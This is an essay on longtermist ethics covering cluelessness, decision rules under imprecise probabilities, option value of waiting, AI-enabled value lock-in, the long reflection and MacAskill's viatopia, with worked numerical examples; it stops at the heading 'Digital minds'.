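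Greaves considers three rules for such cases. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the foundation may either fund or refuse. Under a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set, so both choices are wrong. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks this last rule best explains why people find such decisions uncomfortable. The permissive rule doesn't explain the discomfort, because it makes the decision look like a choice between two identical bales of hay, which people don't find troubling.

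### Mogensen's two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies the permissive rule, which he calls the maximality rule, to the choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Most effective altruists consider this choice easy. Make-A-Wish gives critically ill children a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick, at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen's argument has three premises.

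1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the far future.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's set of probabilities should include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
3. A donor should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.

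A donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

Premise 1 follows from numbers like those in *Astronomical Waste*. Mogensen cites a later estimate by Bostrom that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, a change in extinction risk of one in 10^16 matters as much as one life. More surviving children would affect the environment, economic growth and the pace of invention, and each could change the risk by at least that much in either direction.

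Premise 2 is harder to establish. Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies largely on intuition. He cites studies that disagree about whether parents have correspondingly fewer children when child mortality falls. Even a clear answer would not settle whether a larger population is desirable.

A pair of bets that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga poses a problem for premise 3. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry tomorrow and loses $10 if it rains, and the other does the opposite. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of rain could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the expected value of each bet alone could be anything from −$5 to +$10. The maximality rule therefore allows someone to turn down one bet and then the other, and miss the certain $5. Mogensen knows of no better rule overall.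 Judging each option by its lowest expected value, for example, would require extreme pessimism.

He claims only that his rule is too plausible to dismiss. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. He also doubts projects aimed directly at the far future, such as warning people about the dangers of synthetic biology, because their supporters have to rely on intuitive conjecture.

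### Possibilities missing from the list

Mogensen's donor can describe the main possibilities but can't settle on their probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the situation is worse because people can't even list the relevant possibilities. An engineer in 1800 who listed the effects of burning more coal could have included soot, cheap iron and mining deaths, but probably not global warming. The possibilities people can list may also be too vague to evaluate. For example, "AI systems take over" covers a vast number of futures, some much worse than others. DiGiovanni calls both problems unawareness.

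DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces ordinary expected value with a version meant to include possibilities we haven't thought of. This version assigns a separate expected value to each plausible way of filling in the missing details. On this account, if one strategy does better than another on some of these calculations and worse on others, nobody is justified in ranking either above the other.

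One of his toy examples shows how a small side effect can leave us unable to tell whether an effort is worthwhile. An effort to keep AI from permanently disempowering humanity shifts 10 percentage points of probability from AI rule to a future under benevolent humans, and 1 point from AI rule to a future under malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is 100 units better than AI rule and the malevolent one is 50 units worse, the effort is worth 0.10 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.5. If the benevolent future is only 5 units better and the malevolent one is 100 units worse, the effort is worth 0.10 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5. Someone with only a vague idea of the three futures can't rule out either set of values.

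A shorter statement by DiGiovanni (2026), also titled *Cluelessness*, has three premises.

1. To be justified in preferring A to B for the sake of the impartial good, we must in some sense expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting this idealized self to rank A above B, B above A, or the two as equal.
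3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse for every pair of actions.

Therefore, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of their total consequences. DiGiovanni says people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, because those reasons don't depend on total consequences.

In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (June 2026), Tremlett and Aldred offered $7,000 in prizes for critiques of this argument, and up to $50,000 more for one decisive enough to change the debate. The selected entries appeared in August, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, received 76 essays and did not award the large prize.

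### Assuming that the unknowns cancel

One reply is that undiscovered considerations are like the effects of helping the old lady. Nobody knows which option they favor, so they should count equally for and against each. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration would change our beliefs about the ones still missing, which would break the symmetry. But that change would not by itself show that our earlier beliefs were wrong. A person can rationally give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads and raise it to 60 percent after watching some tosses.

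DiGiovanni's better argument is that people already know something about what they may have missed. For example, researchers are probably more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting, so the known considerations are not a random sample. Robi Rahman, a commenter on the 2026 essay, called this great news, because people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests biases in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine them. If that is right, undiscovered considerations are a case of complex cluelessness. But a critic who thinks the information is nearly worthless could still treat the unknowns as balanced.

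### Using a best guess anyway

Many effective altruists would tell the foundation to pick the most reasonable value of p and act on it. Carl Shulman rejects imprecise credences because he thinks they lead to worse decisions and predictions. Another critic, Gregory Lewis, notes that people do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks this gives them some reason to trust similar guesses about which actions are better.

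This argument is persuasive where guesses can be checked against outcomes. Nobody has a record of correct guesses about the next million years, and DiGiovanni points out that a claim about "better decisions" already assumes some way of averaging over situations. Computer simulations have the same problem. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) simulates agents to test whether acting on precise guesses leads to better results, but whoever writes such a program has to decide how often each kind of situation arises.

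MacAskill and Greaves argue that unawareness poses no deeper challenge than ordinary uncertainty, since people can still make trade-offs between possibilities they know little about. DiGiovanni replies that precise trade-offs require precisely described outcomes. If the foundation assigned a number to "everything we haven't thought of," a small change in that number might reverse the decision, and the evidence would not favor either number.

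Everyday decisions raise a different objection. Greaves observes that choosing a career, having children and going to war all meet her conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make such choices somewhat arbitrarily and are not paralyzed. She suggests that deferring too much to a sense of cluelessness in charity may be a pathology, or that her conditions don't identify what troubles people. DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday mechanisms far better and have a better record with them. That is convincing for choosing a career, which millions of people have done before, but less convincing for a government deciding whether to go to war, so the boundary between ordinary uncertainty and cluelessness is not very sharp.

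### Relying on rules of thumb

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) addresses two practical problems: people who are clueless about the long run may be unable to decide anything, and working out the long-run effects of ordinary decisions would demand too much of them. The paper's solution depends on the difference between substantive rationality, which is about whether the chosen option is right, and procedural rationality, which is about whether the person chose it sensibly. A parent who picks the nearest decent school may be procedurally rational with no idea how the choice will affect people centuries from now.

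DiGiovanni objects that a rule's favoring A doesn't show that A has better consequences unless we have reason to think the rule tracks consequences. He's right, but this is a poor objection to the parent, who makes no claim about the 25th century. It is a better objection to a foundation that claims its grants improve the long-term future based only on a rule of thumb. Because luck affects results so much, procedural rationality may be enough for someone to count as wise, but it doesn't show which large projects to support.

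Past success could be a reason to trust some rules. Brian Tomasik, another effective altruist, suggests that an altruist in 1800 could have done little better than to promote peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions. DiGiovanni accepts such cases as weak evidence, but doubts that what worked for two centuries of human welfare will work on a cosmic scale. The success also looks less certain if animals count, because the richer and more stable societies of the 20th century invented factory farming.

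### Plans that look good on many hypotheses

A planner could look for actions that do well on most known hypotheses. If an action does better than the alternatives under every probability assignment in the set, even Mogensen's rule favors it. But the known hypotheses are not a random sample, so agreement among them may only show that similar people thought of them.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize in the competition, argues that preferences should come in degrees. One measure he proposes takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For the foundation's project, the range from −5 to +8 has a midpoint of 1.5 and a half-width of 6.5, so the score against doing nothing is

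1.5 / 6.5 = 0.23.

A score above 1 means the whole range is above zero. Using this score seems more sensible than a rule that removes every preference if even one probability in the range would reverse it. But if the bottom of the range were −9, the score would be −0.5 / 8.5, or about −0.06, and the project would look slightly worse than doing nothing. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can estimate the ends of such ranges well enough to use the measure.

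It may be easier to rule options out than to choose the best one. Mogensen notes that someone who thinks bednets are harmful because they increase the population should probably support family planning, not Make-A-Wish. Suppose bednets have an expected value of +12 on one probability function and −10 on another, family planning has −10 and +12, and Make-A-Wish has 0 on both. Neither bednets nor family planning beats Make-A-Wish on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an expected value of +1 on each.

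The first-prize essay makes a general argument of this sort, and it is the most direct challenge to the claim that no action is ever preferable to another. The argument rules out some options but doesn't settle the choice among the rest, so the donor in this example still can't rank bednets against family planning. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, also doubts that anyone can reliably identify the options it rules out.

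### Whether "become wiser first" escapes the objection

Bostrom's advice to build civilization's capacity to deliberate seems to avoid the problem, because people can follow it without knowing which projects are good. Suppose the foundation could commission a study that would reveal whether faster gene synthesis mainly helps defenders or attackers. It would fund the project only if defenders would benefit more, for an expected value of 50p, which is between 22.5 and 29. Refusing now is worth 0, and funding now is worth between −5 and +8. If the study costs less than 21, it is the best option on every probability in the set, so the foundation can prefer it without knowing whether the project is good.

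The calculation leaves out any side effects of the study, which might show attackers what is possible or delay a defense that people need soon. If these side effects could be worth anything from −40 to +40, the study's total value before costs would range from −17.5 to +69, and the study would no longer be clearly better than doing nothing. Becoming wiser is also an action with unknown long-run effects.

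How serious this is depends on what people do to become wiser. Building a movement or trying to spread good values changes who has power and what they pay attention to, so the side effects could easily outweigh the benefit. Quiet research and saving money look safer, but DiGiovanni thinks even these could do harm. If someone saves for later, other people might copy them and leave an urgent project without funds. Spending a year on one question may shape which strategies a researcher thinks of afterward.

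These harms seem small beside the possible value of the research, but DiGiovanni warns that such impressions give too much weight to the effects people intend. Physicists who studied uranium in the 1930s wanted to understand the atom, and Rotblat's case shows that the side effects of knowledge can be enormous. Most research is not like that, though, and a study of how institutions prepared for past dangers is less likely to arm anyone. So the case for becoming wiser is strongest when the inquiry is cheap, discreet and unlikely to give anyone new powers. Even then, it requires judging that the unseen side effects are small or roughly balanced, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody can justify that kind of judgment.

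In the comments under DiGiovanni's 2026 essay, Elias Schmied wrote that his main doubt was whether the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the intuitive benefits. One proposed danger was a race among powerful agents to commit themselves before their rivals do. When another reader asked whether people would always be clueless, DiGiovanni said that they might be able to compare some actions if they had much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, though he thought these would be very hard to get.

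That answer leaves open that inquiry could eventually succeed, but it doesn't show that trying has better expected consequences than not trying. DiGiovanni argues for studying the question anyway, partly on grounds of honesty. He thinks people who work on AI risk only because nobody has suggested anything better should admit this to themselves, since they will then be more open to better ideas.

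## Irreversible mistakes and the value of keeping options open

Being open to better ideas helps only while people can still act on them. When Arkhipov refused to let B-59 fire its torpedo in 1962, the officers could have raised the question again an hour later, but nobody could have called the torpedo back if he had agreed. Many longtermists think this difference is a reason to give something up to keep choices open. How much to give up depends on what people would learn while they waited and how dangerous the wait would be.

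### Degrees of irreversibility

Some mistakes are expensive to undo. A city that builds a motorway through its old center can tear it up later, but only by spending a lot of money. Other mistakes persist because the only people who could undo them no longer want to. A ruler who has abolished elections could restore them quickly and at little expense, but he wants to stay in power. Nobody can undo a third kind of mistake, however much they want to or however much they spend. Human extinction is the clearest example, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

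The ruler of a permanent tyranny could end it by signing an order, but his subjects would have no way to end it, so how reversible it is depends on whose position one takes. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes this case from a dystopia that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to leave. For example, every country might spend most of its income on weapons because its neighbors do. The countries could leave this situation, but the first to disarm would be ruined.

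Locked-in values are harder to recognize as a mistake. Ord calls one such case a "desired dystopia," in which people "do want that world, yet they are misguided" (quoted in *What is lock-in*, an online comparison of definitions). Nothing physical would stop them from changing course, but they would judge every argument for doing so by the values they already held.

An early claim on resources in space would probably begin as a mistake that is costly to undo. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), Jordan Stone and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, estimate the costs of two versions. The first country there could occupy the best orbits and lunar sites, which would add about $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 percent, to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar project. It could also place interceptors in orbit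 to destroy rivals' rockets during launch, which would cost it roughly $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years.

Rivals could respond by launching more rockets than the interceptors can stop, by attacking the interceptors, or by threatening war on Earth. Stone and colleagues give about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that others could still overcome, and about 5 percent that keeping rivals out leads to complete domination. In the remaining 10 percent, power in space reflects power on Earth. These estimates are judgments, but they show how a reversible mistake can become irreversible. A claim that rivals could contest in its first year might be impossible to challenge once the claimant's economy had outgrown everyone else's.

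A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an EA Forum discussion, argues that reversal is always a matter of resources and coordination, and that with enough resources, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. That seems right about what is possible. But a planner needs to know whether anyone is likely to attempt the reversal, and if a world's inhabitants are content, they may not, even if it would take very little.

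### How lock-in could last

Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors had other ideas, officials stopped obeying, or foreigners invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes. They claim it would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The feasibility of such an institution does not imply that anyone will build one.

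Preserving the statement is the easier part, because a digital system can keep several copies, compare them and repair any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and the system checks them all once a year. A single copy would last 100 years on average. With three copies, a majority would become corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with eleven, about once in two billion years.

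Somebody still has to interpret the statement when a new situation arises. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that an institution could store AI systems, or even software copies of human minds, that understand what the founders meant. It could consult them on each new question and then reset them so that they never drift. Similar systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, so the rulers would not need anyone's cooperation. Copies in many places would protect the institution from natural disasters. It could also withstand human enemies if, as the authors assume, most of the world's economic and military power supported it at the start.

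To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million, and no government has a record that could show it meets this standard. The calculation about copies also holds only if their errors are independent. If every stored system misread the founders in the same way, a vote among them would confirm the mistake. That would defeat the founders' purpose, but it might not free anyone else, because the institution could enforce the wrong interpretation just as reliably.

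In a later interview quoted in *What is lock-in*, Finnveden defines a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. By this definition, a tyranny that survives for a million years through a series of lucky escapes was not locked in at the beginning, because its survival was unlikely. The definition applies to good properties as well as bad ones, so it covers a lasting ban on slavery as well as lasting slavery.

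Rulers could, like Ord's totalitarian government, use each period in power to develop the means for a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025) and imagines leaders of a world government who secure 10 years in power, then another 20, then another 40, and so on.

If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, seventeen terms would last more than 1.3 million years. Leaders with a 90 percent chance of completing each term would have a 17 percent chance of completing all seventeen, or 84 percent if the chance per term were 99 percent. If every term lasted ten years, they would need 100,000 terms to reach a million years, and even 99 percent per term would give them practically no chance. So the argument depends on whether leaders can really use each period of power to secure a longer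 one. Dynasties have had plenty of time to prepare for the next generation and have usually lost power anyway, but they could not replace their generals with machines. If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone can build a permanent institution.

### What economists proved about waiting

Two economics papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry, gave a precise reason for caution about irreversible choices. Both consider a decision where one option permanently rules out another and better information will arrive later. They show that a planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

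A made-up case shows how this works. A government could flood a valley to make a reservoir, which would bring a gain of 10 in the first decade. There is a 50 percent chance that the valley contains nothing special, and then the reservoir is worth a further 60. There is also a 50 percent chance that rare plants there will prove medically valuable, and then flooding the valley causes a later loss of 40. Biologists will know which is true in ten years. The expected value of building now is

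10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 20.

That is better than never building. But if the government waits and builds only if the biologists find nothing, the expected value is

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30.

Waiting would be worth only 10 if the government learned nothing, because it would build anyway and just miss the first decade's gain. The other 20, which economists call quasi-option value, comes from being able to use what the biologists find.

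More generally, let a be the immediate gain from acting, p the chance of good news, and h the later harm if the news is bad. Waiting is better when

(1 − p) × h > a,

which here means 20 > 10. The size of the benefit in the good case does not appear, because a government that waits can still collect it. If the biologists thought the reservoir might be worth 600 instead of 60, waiting would still be the better choice, and by the same margin.

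The result raises the standard for irreversible projects, but some will still meet it. If the first decade's gain were 25, the government should build at once. The argument assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. If engineers had to flood part of the valley to learn how it would respond, a small trial would be better than waiting.

### When waiting pays

The same reasoning applies to a choice between views about what a good future would be. Suppose a government can permanently commit its country to a view that is 60 percent likely to be right. The commitment is worth 100 if the view is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected value is 60. The government could instead deliberate first, giving up 10 in value, and then commit to whatever view the deliberation supports.

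If deliberation is certain to find the right answer, waiting is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If it has a 70 percent chance of doing so, waiting is worth 60, the same as committing now. If the chance is 60 percent, waiting is worth 50, because the country loses 10 by waiting for an answer no more reliable than the one it started with.

Waiting may also be dangerous. Let r be the reliability of the verdict and x the chance of a catastrophe during the wait that committing now would have prevented. The value of waiting becomes

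(1 − x) × 100 × r − 10.

| Reliability of the verdict | Value of a safe wait | Value with a 10% risk of catastrophe | Highest risk at which waiting is no worse than committing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | 30% |
| 90% | 80 | 71 | about 22% |
| 80% | 70 | 62 | 12.5% |
| 70% | 60 | 53 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 44 | none |

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if deliberation is good and waiting is fairly safe. Ord estimates existential risk at one in six per century, and at that rate the risk can quickly outweigh the benefit of waiting. Over two centuries it amounts to about 31 percent, so if committing now would remove that risk, two centuries would be too long to wait even for a perfect answer.

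It matters whether committing would prevent the risk. If the country faced the same 10 percent risk either way, committing would be worth 54 instead of 60, and a verdict that was 80 percent reliable would look better by comparison, at 62. The threat of an asteroid, for example, is a reason to rush to settle the meaning of a good life only if settling it would help deflect the asteroid.

### Uncertainty about what is worth wanting

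Bostrom makes a similar argument about values in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He says our present understanding of value may well be confused, and we might not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is great option value in preserving, and preferably improving, humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer by it. He concludes that the best available way to make the future valuable is probably to ensure that there will be a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely, which requires preventing existential catastrophes.

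People who disagree about values can often accept this argument. Someone who cares only about happiness and someone who cares mostly about knowledge would want different futures, but each could hope that a wiser civilization would come to agree with them. However, the argument requires a civilization to be able both to recognize a bad world and to steer away from it, and some civilizations can do only one of these. The people in the arms race know that their world is bad but cannot leave it, while people in a desired dystopia could leave but see no reason to.

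An obvious objection is that future people may not use their options well. The previous illustration can show how much this matters. Suppose deliberation always finds the truth, but there is only a chance u that whoever is in power will act on it. If they would otherwise fall back on the original view, which is 60 percent likely to be right, waiting is worthwhile when

100u + 60(1 − u) − 10 > 60,

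which is true if u is above 25 percent. If they would otherwise impose something worthless, the requirement is 100u − 10 > 60, and u must be above 70 percent. So a pessimist about future leaders does not have to reject Bostrom's argument entirely. It matters more whether those leaders would be worse than the people who would be making the commitment now.

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives reasons for pessimism about both groups. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, his proposal for a slow repair of human failings, lists flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realize how bad they are. Their morality is partly a contest for status that discourages careful thought in most places. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. Dai finds hope in the progress humans have somehow made on these problems over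 a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which it happened and give nobody the power to end it permanently.

Doing nothing does not reliably preserve those conditions. If governments put off a treaty on space until they understand the subject better, somebody may launch first. A person who dies of old age while philosophers debate life extension has lost every option. In the reservoir example, the valley stays as it is while the biologists work, so the government keeps its choice just by not building. Few choices that concern longtermists are like that, because other people keep acting during the wait. Keeping a choice open may take a good deal of work or require stopping other people from acting, which can close off other choices.

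### The long reflection

The largest application of these ideas is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. In Ord's version, humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then takes its time to work out which future would be best before trying to achieve it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a similar description from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center. The institute's example of an irreversible decision that might deserve such a period is whether to attempt to spread to the stars.

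The proposed lengths vary widely. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and the institute perhaps tens of thousands of years. In 2018 interviews, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a period of a million years. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* should be willing to wait that long for even a small improvement in the outcome, if the wait is safe.

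*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a writer at Forethought, makes a similar argument from the history of moral error. People who settled the galaxy a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them. Settlers sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and settlers today might take factory farming. Every earlier society would have made serious mistakes in settling the galaxy, so it would be surprising if ours did not. The essay adds that people can accept this without believing in objective moral truth, just as they can think harder about how to make something beautiful without believing that beauty is objective.

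This is good evidence that an early commitment would be a mistake. It is weaker evidence that a planned period of reflection would prevent one, since people ended slavery without pausing everything else to think about it. One reader of the essay shares Karnofsky's distrust of long arguments and would prefer to reflect and expand at the same time, checking ideas against experience. But people can correct an error only if they can still act on what they learn, and settlers who had already spread a harmful institution across several star systems might be too far away for anyone to stop.

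### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson argues against the long reflection in Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. His main objection, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length, is that practically irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices, such as where to live, how many children to have and which technologies to buy. These choices influence one another, and within a few decades they produce changes so broad that reversing them would take enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing a few exceptional disasters, and Hanson thinks a body with that much control really would deserve the name "world government."

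He also doubts that the period would end. Generations would grow up in a static world devoted to discussion, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so. He does think people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

In reply, a commenter in the same discussion suggests that during the long reflection society could allow very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and refuse only those that nobody could reverse even in principle, as long as it stayed committed to finding the truth. This would make the task much smaller, because no government would have to control where people live. But it would also give less protection, since a society could drift into a desired dystopia through steps that were all reversible in principle.

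Other commenters say that Hanson exaggerates how strange a static society would be. Most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, and many people today vote for less change. This answers the claim that such a society is impossible, but not the worry that it would never end. It may even strengthen that worry, because people who are comfortable without change have less reason to vote for it.

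In a third reply, one commenter would rather risk the endless reflection that Hanson fears than let AI destroy humanity or let competition between edited copies of human minds erode human values. Hanson described a world of such copies in his book *The Age of Em*, and some participants suspect that he wants a different future than they do. In what seems to be his own response, Hanson denies that he lacks values. He says that the world in the book contains a great deal that he values, and that he has little confidence that rules imposed after a long reflection would improve it. On that view, deliberation is not reliable enough to justify its downsides, as in the lower rows of the table.

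Hanson's point about control is the strongest of these, and the long reflection's defenders mostly scale back their proposal instead of answering him. *For A Deep Reflection* grants that freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't tenable and reports that Ord never meant his proposal to be exact. In comments on Dai's essay, Ord describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process through which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He warns that trying to formalize this process could make getting stuck more likely. This version requires much less central control, but it is harder to say when it has begun or what it forbids.

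### Whether safety can come first

Ord's sequence puts safety before reflection. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space colonization and the enhancement of human thinking. Those are the questions that people were supposed to leave for the reflection. Suppose that the only way to prevent engineered pandemics were for one world authority to monitor every laboratory. Creating that authority would make people safer, but it would also settle a question about who should hold power, perhaps irreversibly.

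Dai would change the order because he thinks people cannot secure the future until they have mostly corrected their flaws. Even a humanity safe from every outside danger, he argues, might go off course early or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Ord replies that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. Dai and Ord still disagree about whether existential security must come before reflection or results from it. If Dai is right, waiting cannot be safe at the start, and the column of the table that applies is the one with a risk of catastrophe.

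steven0461, in *steven0461's Shortform Feed*, raises a different problem about the sequence. Any intelligence able to protect humanity from everything that would distort its values, without also blocking what would improve them, would already have to know the difference. It could probably use that knowledge to calculate much of the answer and skip the long wait. This is a good argument against a finely controlled reflection that lasts for millennia. It has less force against Ord's messier version, where nobody claims to know in advance which influences are good.

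### How much AI could shorten it

Some recent proposals involve a much shorter wait. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of reflection with the help of AI might achieve more than people alone could in 1,000 years. A shorter wait would make delay much more attractive because it leaves less time for a catastrophe.

Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), argues that the estimate treats two activities as one. The first is learning, in which people form more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed this up enormously. The second, which he calls becoming, is a change in what people value and how they decide. He thinks becoming takes engagement, experience and practice, and so happens at the pace of a human life.

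In his main example, an AI system tells a person, after countless simulations, that with enough reflection he would want to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure. The report may be perfectly accurate, but the person still doesn't care about the structure, and he would come to value it only by going through the reflection himself. He could let the system act on behalf of the person he would become, but he would have to live in a world built for someone whose values he finds alien.

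Predicting his decision does not help either. The prediction speeds nothing up if he would have made the same choice without hearing it, and it replaces his reflection if hearing it caused the choice.

The distinction seems sound, though it leaves open how much of the reflection is learning. Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether insects can suffer or whether a policy makes people poorer, and AI could settle some of these questions quickly. Torges also allows that his argument is weaker if there are objective moral facts and grasping them is enough to motivate people. But where his argument applies, a reflection that lasts only months would leave out most of what Ord and MacAskill wanted it for, because people would get an answer before they had changed enough to accept it.

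### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of a more general aim, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future." The name means roughly "by way of this place." A society could aim for viatopia without knowing where it should end up, just as a teenager with no idea of a career can still see that a good education will keep more careers open.

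MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their plans abhorrent. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, give up on the big picture and fix the most urgent problem, then the next one. MacAskill thinks this approach has much merit, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. Someone who only fixes urgent problems has no way to decide between faster AI to cure diseases and slower AI to allow time for better institutions.

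To describe viatopia, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, very low levels of catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. These include keeping many possible futures open, having people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and having debates in which better arguments win over time.

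Viatopia is MacAskill's answer to what people should aim at when they do not know which future is best. The idea grew out of his *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays in which he argues that longtermists pay too much attention to survival and too little to how good the future will be if humanity survives. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, raising the value of a surviving future from 10 percent of what is possible to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk of not surviving. The figures fit a 20 percent chance of not surviving, which makes the current expected value 0.8 × 10 = 8. Either change would raise it to 10. According to the summary, MacAskill thinks it is much less clear whether anyone can bring about such an improvement, and he considers this the best argument against his position.

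Viatopia avoids part of Hanson's objection, because a society can trade, invent and argue on its way to somewhere better without stopping the world for 10,000 years. But safety and open options still conflict. MacAskill's list includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making viatopia's structures hard to overturn. The authority that monitors every laboratory would help with the second aim but might damage the first. He calls the list provisional and doesn't say how much weight each item should get. A summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, includes among the open questions how widely a viatopia should distribute power, who should have it, and when people should make the major decisions. Hanson and Ord might well agree on the list of goods and still disagree about all three questions.

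Keeping futures open is not always desirable. One reader of Dai's essay tentatively suggests that humanity should bind itself not to stray too far from the values of 2026, in case a destructive ideology takes over, but notes that earlier civilizations with this rule might have locked in the duty of wives to obey their husbands. A viatopia has to let people reject today's values while making it hard for them to adopt worse ones, but people do not yet know which new values would be worse.

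*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how a society might get there, using the same mechanism as lock-in escape velocity. The country that leads in AI might pause development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they need another month, and later a few more. Or they might invite every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one that lasts a year. MacAskill thinks a month is far more achievable than a ban lasting decades. The people who extend the pause would also know more, and have better AI advice, than anyone who set its length today.

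The mechanism does not favor good outcomes, since a ruler could use a temporary emergency in the same way. The rule for ending a pause therefore matters a great deal. In Hanson's scenario, the reflection continues unless a strong consensus ends it, so a small group can make it permanent. A small group would not have that power if the pause expired unless people voted to renew it. But such a pause could end too early, because some participants expect to gain by resuming first. The leading country can also pause alone for a month without losing its lead only if its closest rival is more than a month behind.

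## Philosophical mistakes that could become permanent

A pause of a month or a year might be long enough to write a temporary constitution, but not to settle questions philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years. A civilization that has to act before they are settled needs to know which of them it must get right first and which can wait.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, says he thinks a philosophical mistake is existential only if it leads humanity more permanently down the wrong path. He points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on. Some of these questions are trivial, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Others, such as whether a fetus is a person, are among the most disputed in politics, and mistakes about them can do great harm even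 if they aren't existential.

An important philosophical question can lead to an irreversible civilizational mistake only if somebody is about to act on an answer, a wrong answer would destroy much of the future's value, and something would prevent people from correcting it later. Most moral errors can be corrected later. If factory farming is wrong, it is wrong on an enormous scale, but parliaments can still abolish it.

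Carlsmith adds that the stakes often shrink as a case gets stranger. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and if the pattern counts as alive, it probably lacks most of what made life seem valuable. This is reassuring only when the features that make a case strange are connected to the features that matter to us.

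### Digital minds

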